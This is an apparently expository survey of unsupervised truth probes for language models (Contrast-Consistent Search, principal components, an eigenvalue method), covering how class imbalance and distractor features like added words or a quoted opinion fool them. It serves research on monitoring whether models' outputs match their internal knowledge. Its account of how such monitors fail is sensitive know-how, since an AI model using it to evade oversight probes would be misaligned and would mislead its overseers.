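Taking the difference removes whatever depends only on the question, and centering removes the average effect of the answer word. Anything that depends on the question and answer together remains. This includes truth, since "Yes" is true after some questions and false after others. It also includes answer confidence, because the model may lean toward "Yes" on one question and "No" on another, and agreement with an opinion quoted in the prompt. Another such property is whether the answer matches the sentiment of a word in the text. For a sarcastic review such as "A great film if you have insomnia", the answer "positive" matches the word "great" but is false.

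Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a case of this in COPA, one of the ten datasets. Each COPA prompt describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and its two copies end in "1" and "2". For "The host served dinner to his guests", one option is that the guests went hungry and the other is that they were gracious. In Llama 2 7B, the most prominent direction in the pairs tracked whether the chosen option was pleasant or unpleasant. Its accuracy at identifying the right option was little better than chance, while the second most prominent direction was 70% accurate. The two options often differed in sentiment, although nobody had added it to the dataset as a distraction.

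### Using the pairs with labels and without them

With labels, Burns and colleagues trained a logistic regression on both centered activations of each pair to predict which answer was right. Such a probe has one set of weights, u, for the "Yes" activation a⁺ and another, v, for the "No" activation a⁻. Its score, apart from a constant, can be split into two parts:

u·a⁺ + v·a⁻ = ½(u − v)·(a⁺ − a⁻) + ½(u + v)·(a⁺ + a⁻)

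The first part uses the difference between the copies. The second uses their sum, which still contains the subject of the question. If most questions about Japan in the training data had the answer "No", the probe could learn to associate Japan with "No". A labeled probe gets the full benefit of the pairs only if it uses the differences alone, which means requiring v = −u.

Without labels, the simplest method is to take the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. If truth is the main thing left after centering, that direction should separate questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No". The probe projects each difference onto this direction and splits the questions at zero. The split doesn't show which side means "Yes", so a researcher has to determine that separately.

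Burns and colleagues also tried looking for two clusters, since a direction can have high variance merely because the model stores something on a large scale. For each direction, they added the variances on the two sides of zero, divided the sum by the total variance, and looked for the direction with the lowest ratio. If the differences project to −2, −2, 2 and 2, neither side has any variance, so the ratio is 0. If they project to −3, −1, 1 and 3, each side has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 5, so the ratio is 2/5. Doubling all the projections would not change either ratio.

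### How much the pairs do on their own

The best-known method built on these pairs is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe to give the two copies scores that sum to one and are each close to zero or one. Burns and colleagues' own comparison suggests that most of the method's success comes from the pairs rather than from this training rule. The averages below cover five models and leave out a sixth, T0, which its developers had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

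| Method | Truth labels in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output, with the cutoff set to split the answers evenly | No | 67.2% |
| Top principal component of the differences | No | 69.2% |
| Search for two clusters in the differences | No | 69.8% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the pairs | Yes | 83.7% |

The two simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. These figures slightly overstate how close the methods come, because guessing already gives 50%. Above that baseline, they achieve 91% and 93% of CCS's gain. Another table in the same paper lists their accuracies as slightly higher, at 70.1% and 70.2%.

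All three unlabeled methods classify a question by projecting its difference, a⁺ − a⁻, onto a direction and checking the sign, and they differ only in which direction they use. CCS averages the probability that the "Yes" copy is true with the probability that the "No" copy is false, and answers "Yes" if the result is above one half. That happens exactly when the "Yes" copy has the higher score. Both copies go through the same linear probe, so its constant cancels and only the sign of w·(a⁺ − a⁻) matters.

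Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that even untrained probes with random weights were far more than 50% accurate, though less accurate than trained probes. This is partly because the evaluation uses the test labels to reverse any probe that scores below 50%. But in the three-number example, any direction that isn't at a right angle to truth would also classify both questions correctly once its sign was correct. Roger also ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy declined only slightly. These tests used only datasets on which a probe trained on labels was at least 90% accurate, so truth may be harder to find in other datasets.

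The results on T0 limit how far this argument goes. The top principal component was only 58.9% accurate, compared with 77.6% for CCS and 76.7% for the cluster search. All three used the same pairs, so the choice of direction can matter a great deal.

### Confidence and consistency in the variance

It may seem a coincidence that a method with no rule about truth does nearly as well as one designed around it. The algebra of variance explains much of the similarity. For a given direction, let x be the score of the centered "Yes" copy and y the score of the centered "No" copy. Then

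Var(x − y) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2Cov(x, y)

Centering makes both averages zero, so this equals E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy], where E means the average over questions. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, a form of confidence. The last term, the covariance term, raises the total when x and y have opposite signs, as the scores of a statement and its denial should. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, therefore interprets it as encouraging consistency under negation. The top principal component maximizes the sum, so it favors confidence and consistency without an explicit rule for either.

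Along a perfect truth direction, x might be 1 and −1 for two questions while y is −1 and 1. The variance of x − y is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along a direction that reflects only the subject, y equals x, and the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The weakness is that confidence can make up for a lack of consistency. If x and y are unrelated along some direction but each is always 2 or −2, the variance of their difference is 4 + 4 − 0 = 8. That is twice the variance along the truth direction, so principal component analysis would choose this direction instead.

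Something similar seems to happen when researchers read the activation in the wrong place. Schouten and Bloem compared activations at the answer with activations at the period that follows it. On statements about the locations of cities, the top component was 99% accurate at the answer but 51% accurate at the period, where the second component was 97% accurate. On number comparisons, the top component's accuracy fell from 100% at the answer to 56% at the period, where the fourth component was the accurate one. CCS was still accurate at the period, scoring 98% on the city statements and 92% on the number comparisons.

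Schouten and Bloem fixed the simpler method by subtracting the variance of the individual activations from the variance of the differences. In the formula above, this removes the two confidence terms and leaves only −2Cov(x, y). At the period, accuracy rose to 99% for cities and 93% for number comparisons. The pairs in these datasets did contain the information a probe needed, but looking for the largest variation was no longer the right way to find it.

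### The balance hidden in the centering step

Subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the effect of the word "Yes", along with anything else the "Yes" copies have in common. If "Yes" is usually the right answer, most of those copies are true, so the subtraction also removes part of the truth signal.

Let τᵢ be +1 if the right answer to question i is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Write the two activations as

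aᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + y + τᵢt and aᵢ⁻ = cᵢ + n − τᵢt

where cᵢ is the content of the question, t is the truth direction, and the vectors y and n are now the effects of the words "Yes" and "No". If m is the average of τ and c̄ the average content, the two group averages are c̄ + y + mt and c̄ + n − mt. Subtracting each average from its group and then taking the difference gives

dᵢ = 2(τᵢ − m)t

With balanced answers, m is 0 and the difference is ±2t, as in the three-number example. Because τ² is always 1, the variance of τ is 1 − m². Centering therefore leaves truth with a fraction 1 − m² of the variance it would have in balanced data, not counting rescaling.

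| Share of "Yes" answers | m | Truth variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

Mild imbalance reduces truth's variance only slightly, but the variance falls faster as the imbalance grows. Features unrelated to truth keep their full variance, so one of them may end up with more variance than truth. A feature with half of truth's variance in balanced data would become the top component once more than about 85% of the answers were "Yes".

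A probe that found the exact truth direction could still make mistakes. If the answer to 90% of the questions is "Yes", each of those questions gets a difference of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 along t, while each question whose answer is "No" gets −3.6. The signs are right, but the differences for the "Yes" questions are close to zero. If truth registers at 0.7 instead of 1 for one of them, its difference becomes −0.2 and the probe classifies its answer as "No".

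At 100%, there is nothing left to find, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the same limit for pairs in which researchers already know which response is desired. If every desired response differs from its partner by the same vector, the differences have no variance and the top component is undefined. The procedure in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this by multiplying each labeled difference by +1 or −1 at random before computing the top component. In unlabeled pairs, balanced answers have the same effect as those random signs.

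### Tests with unbalanced answers

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, so their results could not reveal the problem. Angsten and Hays, in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, repeated some of the experiments after removing questions with one answer or the other. On IMDB, a set of movie reviews, the accuracy and AUROC of CCS fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, where the question is whether one text implies another, they did so only at 10/90. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets. Since AUROC fell too, a misplaced cutoff cannot fully explain the decline, and the probes had probably learned worse directions.

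More recent results fit the derivation less well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on proposed solutions to school math problems and varied the share that were correct. When every training solution was correct, CCS and the top principal component did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with the balanced set or better, although the derivation implies that the truth signal should have vanished.

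A likely weak point is the assumption that a model represents truth equally strongly for every question. If it represents some errors strongly and others weakly, the differences vary along the truth direction even when every answer is "No". Correct solutions might vary less in this respect, which would explain the asymmetry, but Canavan and colleagues did not test this.

### Is the method unsupervised?

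Every set of contrast pairs contains equal numbers of true and false statements, because each pair contributes one of each. Researchers still need to balance how often the right answer is "Yes" and how often it is "No", and Angsten and Hays point out that a researcher can't ensure this without knowing the answers. The training objective uses no labels, but Burns and colleagues used labels to select the data for their experiments.

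A researcher can balance the answers without labels by varying the question. For example, to find out whether computer commands are safe, they could ask "Is this safe?" about a random half and "Is this malicious?" about the rest. "Yes" would then be right about half the time, however rare malicious commands are. But centering would no longer remove the claim that a command is safe, since that claim is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. If 99% of the commands are safe, the copy that calls the command safe is also the true copy in 99% of the pairs, so an unlabeled method has little evidence to distinguish truth from the claim of safety. Asking "Is this safe?" about every command doesn't solve this problem, because centering then removes nearly all of both properties.

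One of the main reasons to want such a method is to search for rare failures, where the training data is likely to be severely imbalanced. Canavan and colleagues tested it on sequences of Bash commands. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 at separating safe sequences from malicious ones. A probe trained on labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

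Imbalance harms labeled probes far less because the labels identify the rare class directly. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the best probes trained on one to ten positive examples did better with many negative examples than with a balanced set. Their AUROC rose by an average of 0.045 on a collection of spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a test of honesty in language models. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

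## Contrast-Consistent Search: training on consistency instead of labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) replaces truth labels with the fact that each contrast pair contains one true copy and one false copy, whichever answer is right. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a language model other than truth would give the two copies scores that behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Much of the later work on CCS tests that expectation.

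### The two losses

Let p⁺ be the probe's score for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ its score for the "No" copy, each between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to one, so a probe could minimize this loss by itself by scoring everything 0.5, which would be useless. The confidence loss penalizes that solution because it is zero only when the lower score is zero. Both losses are needed, since a probe could minimize the confidence loss by scoring everything 0. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as enforcing the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

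Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a score of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a score of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Other scores for the same pair compare as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
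| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The scores in the second row imply that cats are not mammals, but the loss is the same as in the first row. A probe that gives every copy the same score can reach a total loss of 0.20 at best, by scoring them all 0.4. The best score is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence loss depends only on how close the lower score is to 0, and not on how close the higher one is to 1. Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias by instead squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the smallest is 0.1, so this symmetric confidence loss is 0.01 and the total is 0.02.

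Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues did this ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, so they didn't need labels to choose among the runs.

The confidence loss in CCS pushes every pair toward a decisive verdict, which makes little sense for questions without a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. A good method would score the opinions near the middle, so most of the variation would come from the math. A method that treated both kinds of text alike would get 50%. No method that used no labels for these tasks reached 60%, and CCS largely separated the math from the politics. Methods that prompt the model for an answer were also overconfident about the opinions, so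 the confidence loss can't be the only cause of the overconfidence.

### From scores to answers

For the cat question, averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so CCS answers "Yes". Scores of 0.9 and 0.85 would also give "Yes", with an average of 0.525, even though they imply that both copies are probably true. The answer depends only on which score is higher, so a probe can be accurate without being consistent or decisive.

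For the same reason, a CCS score is a poor measure of answer confidence. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, 2023) trained CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. On yes/no questions about a passage, the probe on the decoder's activations was 97.8% accurate, even though its scores clustered around 0.5. The encoder probe's scores were much more decisive, but it was only 52.3% accurate.

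### Which end means "true"?

Reversing the sign of a probe's weights and constant turns every score p into 1 − p. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", while the symmetric loss stays at 0.02. The original loss can change slightly, but only because it is biased toward low scores. A probe that is right about every question can therefore have the same loss as one that is wrong about every question, and the researcher cannot tell from the training which one they have found.

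Researchers settle this sign ambiguity with labels. Burns and colleagues calculated each probe's test accuracy under both signs and reported the higher figure. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported model output, sets the sign with its training labels.

Choosing the probe's sign takes very little information from the labels. If a probe with the correct sign is 90% accurate, one known answer identifies that sign 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three identifies it 97% of the time, assuming independent errors. For a probe that is 71% accurate, three known answers identify the correct sign only about 80% of the time.

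Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should make a false statement and joining them with "or" a true one. The side on which the "and" statement falls is then the "false" side. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate such combinations. But the test would not show that a probe had found the wrong property. If the probe tracked what some person believes, the test would probably just identify which side means "this person believes it".

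A sign that is correct in one setting may also be wrong in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 runs of CCS on Google's Gemma 3. In 70 of them, the probe was at least 90% accurate on general factual questions it had not trained on. After long conversations about topics such as chakras, these probes often did worse than chance on such questions, even though the model still answered 95% of them correctly.

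### Accuracy without labels

The overall averages given earlier hide large differences between the six models that Burns and colleagues tested. These are the accuracies for each model across the ten datasets, where calibrated prompting means the model's own output with the cutoff set to split the answers evenly:

| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
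| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| **Average of these five** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |
| T0 (trained on nine of the datasets) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

CCS outperformed prompting by four points on average, but by about two points when T5 is excluded. It was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

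Two other results make it unlikely that CCS merely learned which answer word was more common or copied the model's output. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, including ones with different answer words. Burns and colleagues also put the answer in the middle of the prompt and probed a version of DeBERTa at the end, where its output should carry little information about the answer. CCS was 93.7% accurate on the Amazon reviews in this setup, while the best prediction they could make from the output was 71.6% accurate.

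CCS has done less well on newer benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a method that looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The newer method was 77% accurate on math solutions, compared with 67% for CCS. It reached 91% on questions about popular misconceptions, compared with 63%, and 68% on choosing the better of two responses, compared with 53%. The CCS figures are generous because they use whichever layer and sign gave the highest accuracy.

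### The misleading prefix

CCS is meant to keep working when a model's output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues began their prompts with questions and absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected models to imitate these answers and get the next question wrong despite "knowing" better. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy with calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

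This shows that UnifiedQA's activations still contained information about the right answer when its output had become less reliable. It is weaker evidence that the model believed one answer and output another. Prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect, so the cause may have been the strange format rather than the false content. On movie reviews, the misleading prefix also made both "positive" and "negative" less likely, instead of simply switching UnifiedQA to the wrong answer. Many of the most likely tokens were irrelevant ones, such as numbers.

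The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. CCS stayed accurate on encoder activations, but on activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as with prompting. A probe that reads activations from before a disturbance takes effect may avoid it without detecting a belief. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, but suggested that doing so would be a good stress test.

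### Any yes/no property can have zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and let the probe score the "Yes" copy h and the "No" copy 1 − h. Then:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

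averaged score = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe's loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and its answers follow h. Suppose h is 1 for questions that begin with the letter "I" and 0 for all others. For "Are cats mammals?", the probe gives the "Yes" copy 0 and the "No" copy 1. For "Is Paris in Japan?", it gives the "Yes" copy 1 and the "No" copy 0, so it answers both questions incorrectly.

The scores of a real probe never reach exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem, using the symmetric loss. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. They proved this by replacing both scores p with 1 − p on every question where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. As with the scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this reverses the answer and leaves the loss for that pair unchanged.

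These theorems show only that such probes exist as ways of assigning scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. For a linear probe to follow the letter "I" on new questions, the activations would have to encode whether the attached answer matches that rule, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to compute this. There is much more reason to expect it to compute whether an answer matches an opinion quoted in the prompt.

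Requiring the probe to be linear does less to restrict which patterns it can fit on the training data itself. An activation in GPT-J contains 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred pairs, a linear probe can usually fit almost any pattern of answers. It then tends to learn whichever pattern is easiest to find from a random start, and other features inserted into the text can be easier to find than truth.

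### Random probes and repeated searches

If the loss permits so many solutions, a low loss on the training data is weak evidence of what a probe has learned. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found that the low loss sometimes did not carry over to new questions. The loss on test data could exceed 0.20, the loss of a probe that gives every copy a score of 0.4. Probes with such a high test loss often scored both copies of a question as true or both as false, but they were still accurate because the right copy usually had the higher score.

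Roger also argued that researchers should compare CCS with untrained probes, not with guessing. On some easy datasets, untrained probes averaged about 75% accuracy. The CCS team replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that untrained probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

Results from Fry and colleagues support both sides. Their random probes averaged 63.9% across five datasets and several models, below 75% but well above guessing. CCS averaged 71.1% and labeled probes 86.7%. CCS therefore achieved 57% of the labeled probes' improvement over guessing, but only 31% of their improvement over random probes. On GPT-Neo, a small open model, CCS did slightly worse than random probes (55.1% against 56.0%).

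Roger found 20 accurate probes, all at right angles to one another. On UnifiedQA, removing the first CCS direction from the activations and training again lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that many directions look like truth and that picking out the model's beliefs among them might be hard.

But some or all of these 20 probes may detect the same property. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and CCS finds (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) is at a right angle to the one CCS found but overlaps just as much with the truth direction, so a second search can succeed by detecting the same property. Another of Roger's experiments fits this explanation. After he removed the single direction between the average true and average false activation, both CCS and labeled probes dropped to about 50% accuracy. The 20 probes should therefore be compared by whether they sort statements into roughly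 the same two groups, as the reply from the CCS team suggested.

### Why the confidence term matters more

The name of the method and the argument for it both emphasize consistency. Schouten and Bloem tested how much each loss contributes by training probes on Llama 2 7B with one of the two removed. They used five datasets on which CCS works well and 30 random starts for each:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
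|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish words | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency loss barely affected accuracy on most of these datasets, while removing the confidence loss hurt accuracy on all of them. The stated purpose of the confidence loss is to prevent the solution in which every score is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem therefore prevented that solution in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and excluding directions along which the training activations do not vary. Even with both changes, accuracy without the confidence loss stayed low, between 58% and 74%, so the loss must do more than prevent that solution.

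In experiments, the confidence term pulled the probe toward directions of high variance. Scores near 0 or 1 require w·a to be large in magnitude, and if the length of w is fixed, that means pointing w along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On IMDB, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained only for consistency avoided the high-variance directions almost entirely.

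A small calculation shows why consistency alone is not enough. Let x and y be the values of w·a for the two copies, before the probe converts them into scores. Along one direction, x and y are both 0.01. Both scores are 0.5025, so they sum to 1.005 and the consistency loss is only 0.000025. Along another direction, x is 2 and y is −1.8. The scores are about 0.88 and 0.14, and the consistency loss is about 0.0005, roughly 20 times as high. The first direction has the lower loss because activations barely vary along it, even though only the second direction separates the copies.

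Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative, meaning that x + y should be small compared with x and y themselves. One measure is (x + y)² / (x² + y²), which is 0 when the values are exactly opposite and 2 when they are identical. It is 2 for the first direction and 0.006 for the second, so the second now scores far better. The confidence loss has a similar effect, steering probes away from directions where all the values are small, but it favors high-variance directions even when truth accounts for little of the variance.

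### Replacing the loss

Fry and colleagues had already replaced the CCS loss with an explicit trade-off between two quantities. For a direction of length one, let D be the average of (x − y)² and M the average of (x + y)². Their method finds the direction that minimizes

λM − (1 − λ)D

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Low values of λ put the emphasis on driving the copies apart, and high values on keeping each pair centered on zero. If λ is 0, the result is the top principal component of the differences, the simple method that already comes close to CCS. If λ is 1, only M matters, and the method has the same weakness as consistency alone.

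When Fry and colleagues chose λ to imitate CCS, the new probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS probes, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. When they chose λ for accuracy, the new probes averaged 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for the top principal component. They used labels to choose λ, so the higher accuracy does not show that a label-free method outperforms CCS. Still, the similar accuracy of such different objectives fits the evidence that most of the benefit comes from the pairs themselves.

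Setting λ to ½ removes the need to choose it with labels. The expression becomes ½(M − D), which equals twice the average of xy, so the method looks for the direction along which the two copies most strongly take opposite values. This is the covariance term described earlier, which Schouten and Bloem arrived at from relative consistency. It has an exact solution that does not depend on a random start, because it is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The matrix here is

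K = −Σ(a⁺a⁻ᵀ + a⁻a⁺ᵀ)

summed over all pairs of centered activations.

For the three-number example used earlier to explain contrast pairs, the centered copies are (1.5, 0, 1) and (1.5, 0, −1) for the cat question, and (−1.5, 0, −1) and (−1.5, 0, 1) for the Paris question. K then has these eigenvectors:

| Direction | What it encodes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Truth | 4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Answer word, removed by centering | 0 |
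| (1, 0, 0) | Subject of the question | −9 |

A positive eigenvalue means the copies tend to take opposite values along that direction, and a negative one means they tend to agree. Truth has the largest eigenvalue here, even though the subject has more variance. A probe trained only on the symmetric form of the confidence objective would detect the subject instead.

The eigenvalue method matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy from every random start. When CCS's accuracy varied between starts, the eigenvalue method's accuracy fell within the range of CCS's results. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the starting weights, with a median of 86%, while the eigenvalue method reached 82%.

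### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

CCS returns one probe, but the eigenvalue method returns every direction and measures how strongly the copies oppose each other along each one. If a dataset isolates a single contrasting feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for the Amazon reviews, but for SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually. The eigenvalues were generally more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, so some of CCS's apparent randomness comes from pairs that differ in several ways.

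For COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out, matching the two directions described earlier, the first for pleasantness and the second for the right option. The best of 30 CCS runs reached 68%, and the median was 55%. A researcher without labels could tell from the eigenvalues that COPA contained more than one contrast, but not which one was truth. Schouten and Bloem identified the first direction by reading the examples with the most extreme values, and the second by checking it against labels.

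The same limit applies when one eigenvalue dominates. This is evidence that the pairs differ in one main way, but that difference could as easily be agreement with a quoted opinion as truth.

Researchers can also use the extra directions deliberately. Schouten and Bloem wrote each statement about a city in four versions, affirmative or negated and with the right or wrong country, and applied the method to all four together. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and the third tracked whether it was affirmative or negated. The first two correspond to the general and reversing truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found with labels. The method found them without truth labels, but only because the researchers knew which properties to vary and built a dataset that included every combination.

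## When another feature is more prominent than truth

Training a probe without labels does not favor truth over any other property that differs between the two copies of a question. Farquhar and colleagues tested what such probes detect by adding competing properties to their prompts and checking whether the probes tracked truth or the added property.

They tested CCS, the top principal component of the differences, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They also used T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starts and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

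### Random words after a film review

In the standard contrast pair, one copy of a film review ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both copies for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

All three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla until the words were added, which reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%. The principal component and k-means separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Other CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, found neither property.

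The result varied with the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla than the added word, so the principal component and k-means still found the topic. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The added words affected Flan-T5 less than the other two models.

A labeled probe, trained by logistic regression on the right answers, did well throughout. The random assignment helps this probe because "Banana" is equally common after positive and negative reviews, so it cannot predict the label. But Farquhar and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy on its own training data, where a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues provide better evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They repeated the experiment on the smaller Mistral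 7B and held out 30% of the data for testing. Their labeled probe was 94% accurate, compared with 53% for CCS and 51% for the top principal component.

### Shouldn't a shared word cancel?

One objection to this experiment is that both copies of a review end in the same added word, so subtracting one from the other should remove it, just as it removes the subject of the question. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both copies the same score, and its CCS loss could not fall below 0.20, so training seems unlikely to produce such a probe.

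The answer is that the probe must be reading a combination of the added word and the answer word. Let s be +1 for the copy that ends in "positive" and −1 for the other, let r be +1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A copy is true when s and r match, which makes sr equal to +1. Suppose the activation is

h = c + s·y + b·w + sr·t + sb·v

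where c is the content of the review, y the effect of the answer word, w the effect of the added word, t the truth direction, and v the effect of the combination. Subtracting the "negative" copy from the "positive" one gives

2y + 2r·t + 2b·v

The added word's own direction, w, has gone, as the objection predicts. Centering then removes 2y, which is the same for every review. Truth and the combination both remain, and if v is longer than t, the added word accounts for more of the variation than the review does. The two directions that involve the added word give these scores:

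| Copy | Score along w | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | 1 | 1 |
| "negative", Banana | 1 | −1 |
| "positive", Shed | −1 | −1 |
| "negative", Shed | −1 | 1 |

A probe along v gives the two copies opposite scores, so its CCS loss can be low. It classifies every Banana prompt as positive and every Shed prompt as negative, regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem describes this kind of probe. When readers raised the objection, a co-author gave the same explanation.

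A model may encode such a useless combination without any purpose. For v to exist, "positive" only has to change the activation differently when the next word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed". The probe reads Chinchilla's activation at the added word, and the model could easily carry information about the answer forward to those two words in slightly different ways.

There is also evidence that models represent combinations of seemingly unrelated features. In experiments by Marks, cited by Laurito and colleagues, linear probes could read such combinations. On LLaMA 2 13B, for example, a probe could tell whether a sentence had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". Laurito and colleagues' plots of the film reviews are more direct evidence. The first principal component of the differences separated the prompts by their added word, which could not happen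 if subtraction removed all information about that word.

Stricter centering would not easily fix this. Truth is itself a combination of the review and the answer word, so removing every such combination would remove truth too.

### Alice's stated opinion

People's opinions are common in real datasets, unlike the word "Banana" at the end of half the entries. In the second experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It gives a review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

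The unlabeled probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. One statement of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5 but not in Flan-T5, so Farquhar and colleagues used five statements for that model, including "She says it's clearly positive". Probing a different layer of Chinchilla did not solve the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same, which is much simpler than detecting what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", the copy that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the other copy doesn't. A probe could detect this repetition even in a model that had no representation of anyone's opinion.

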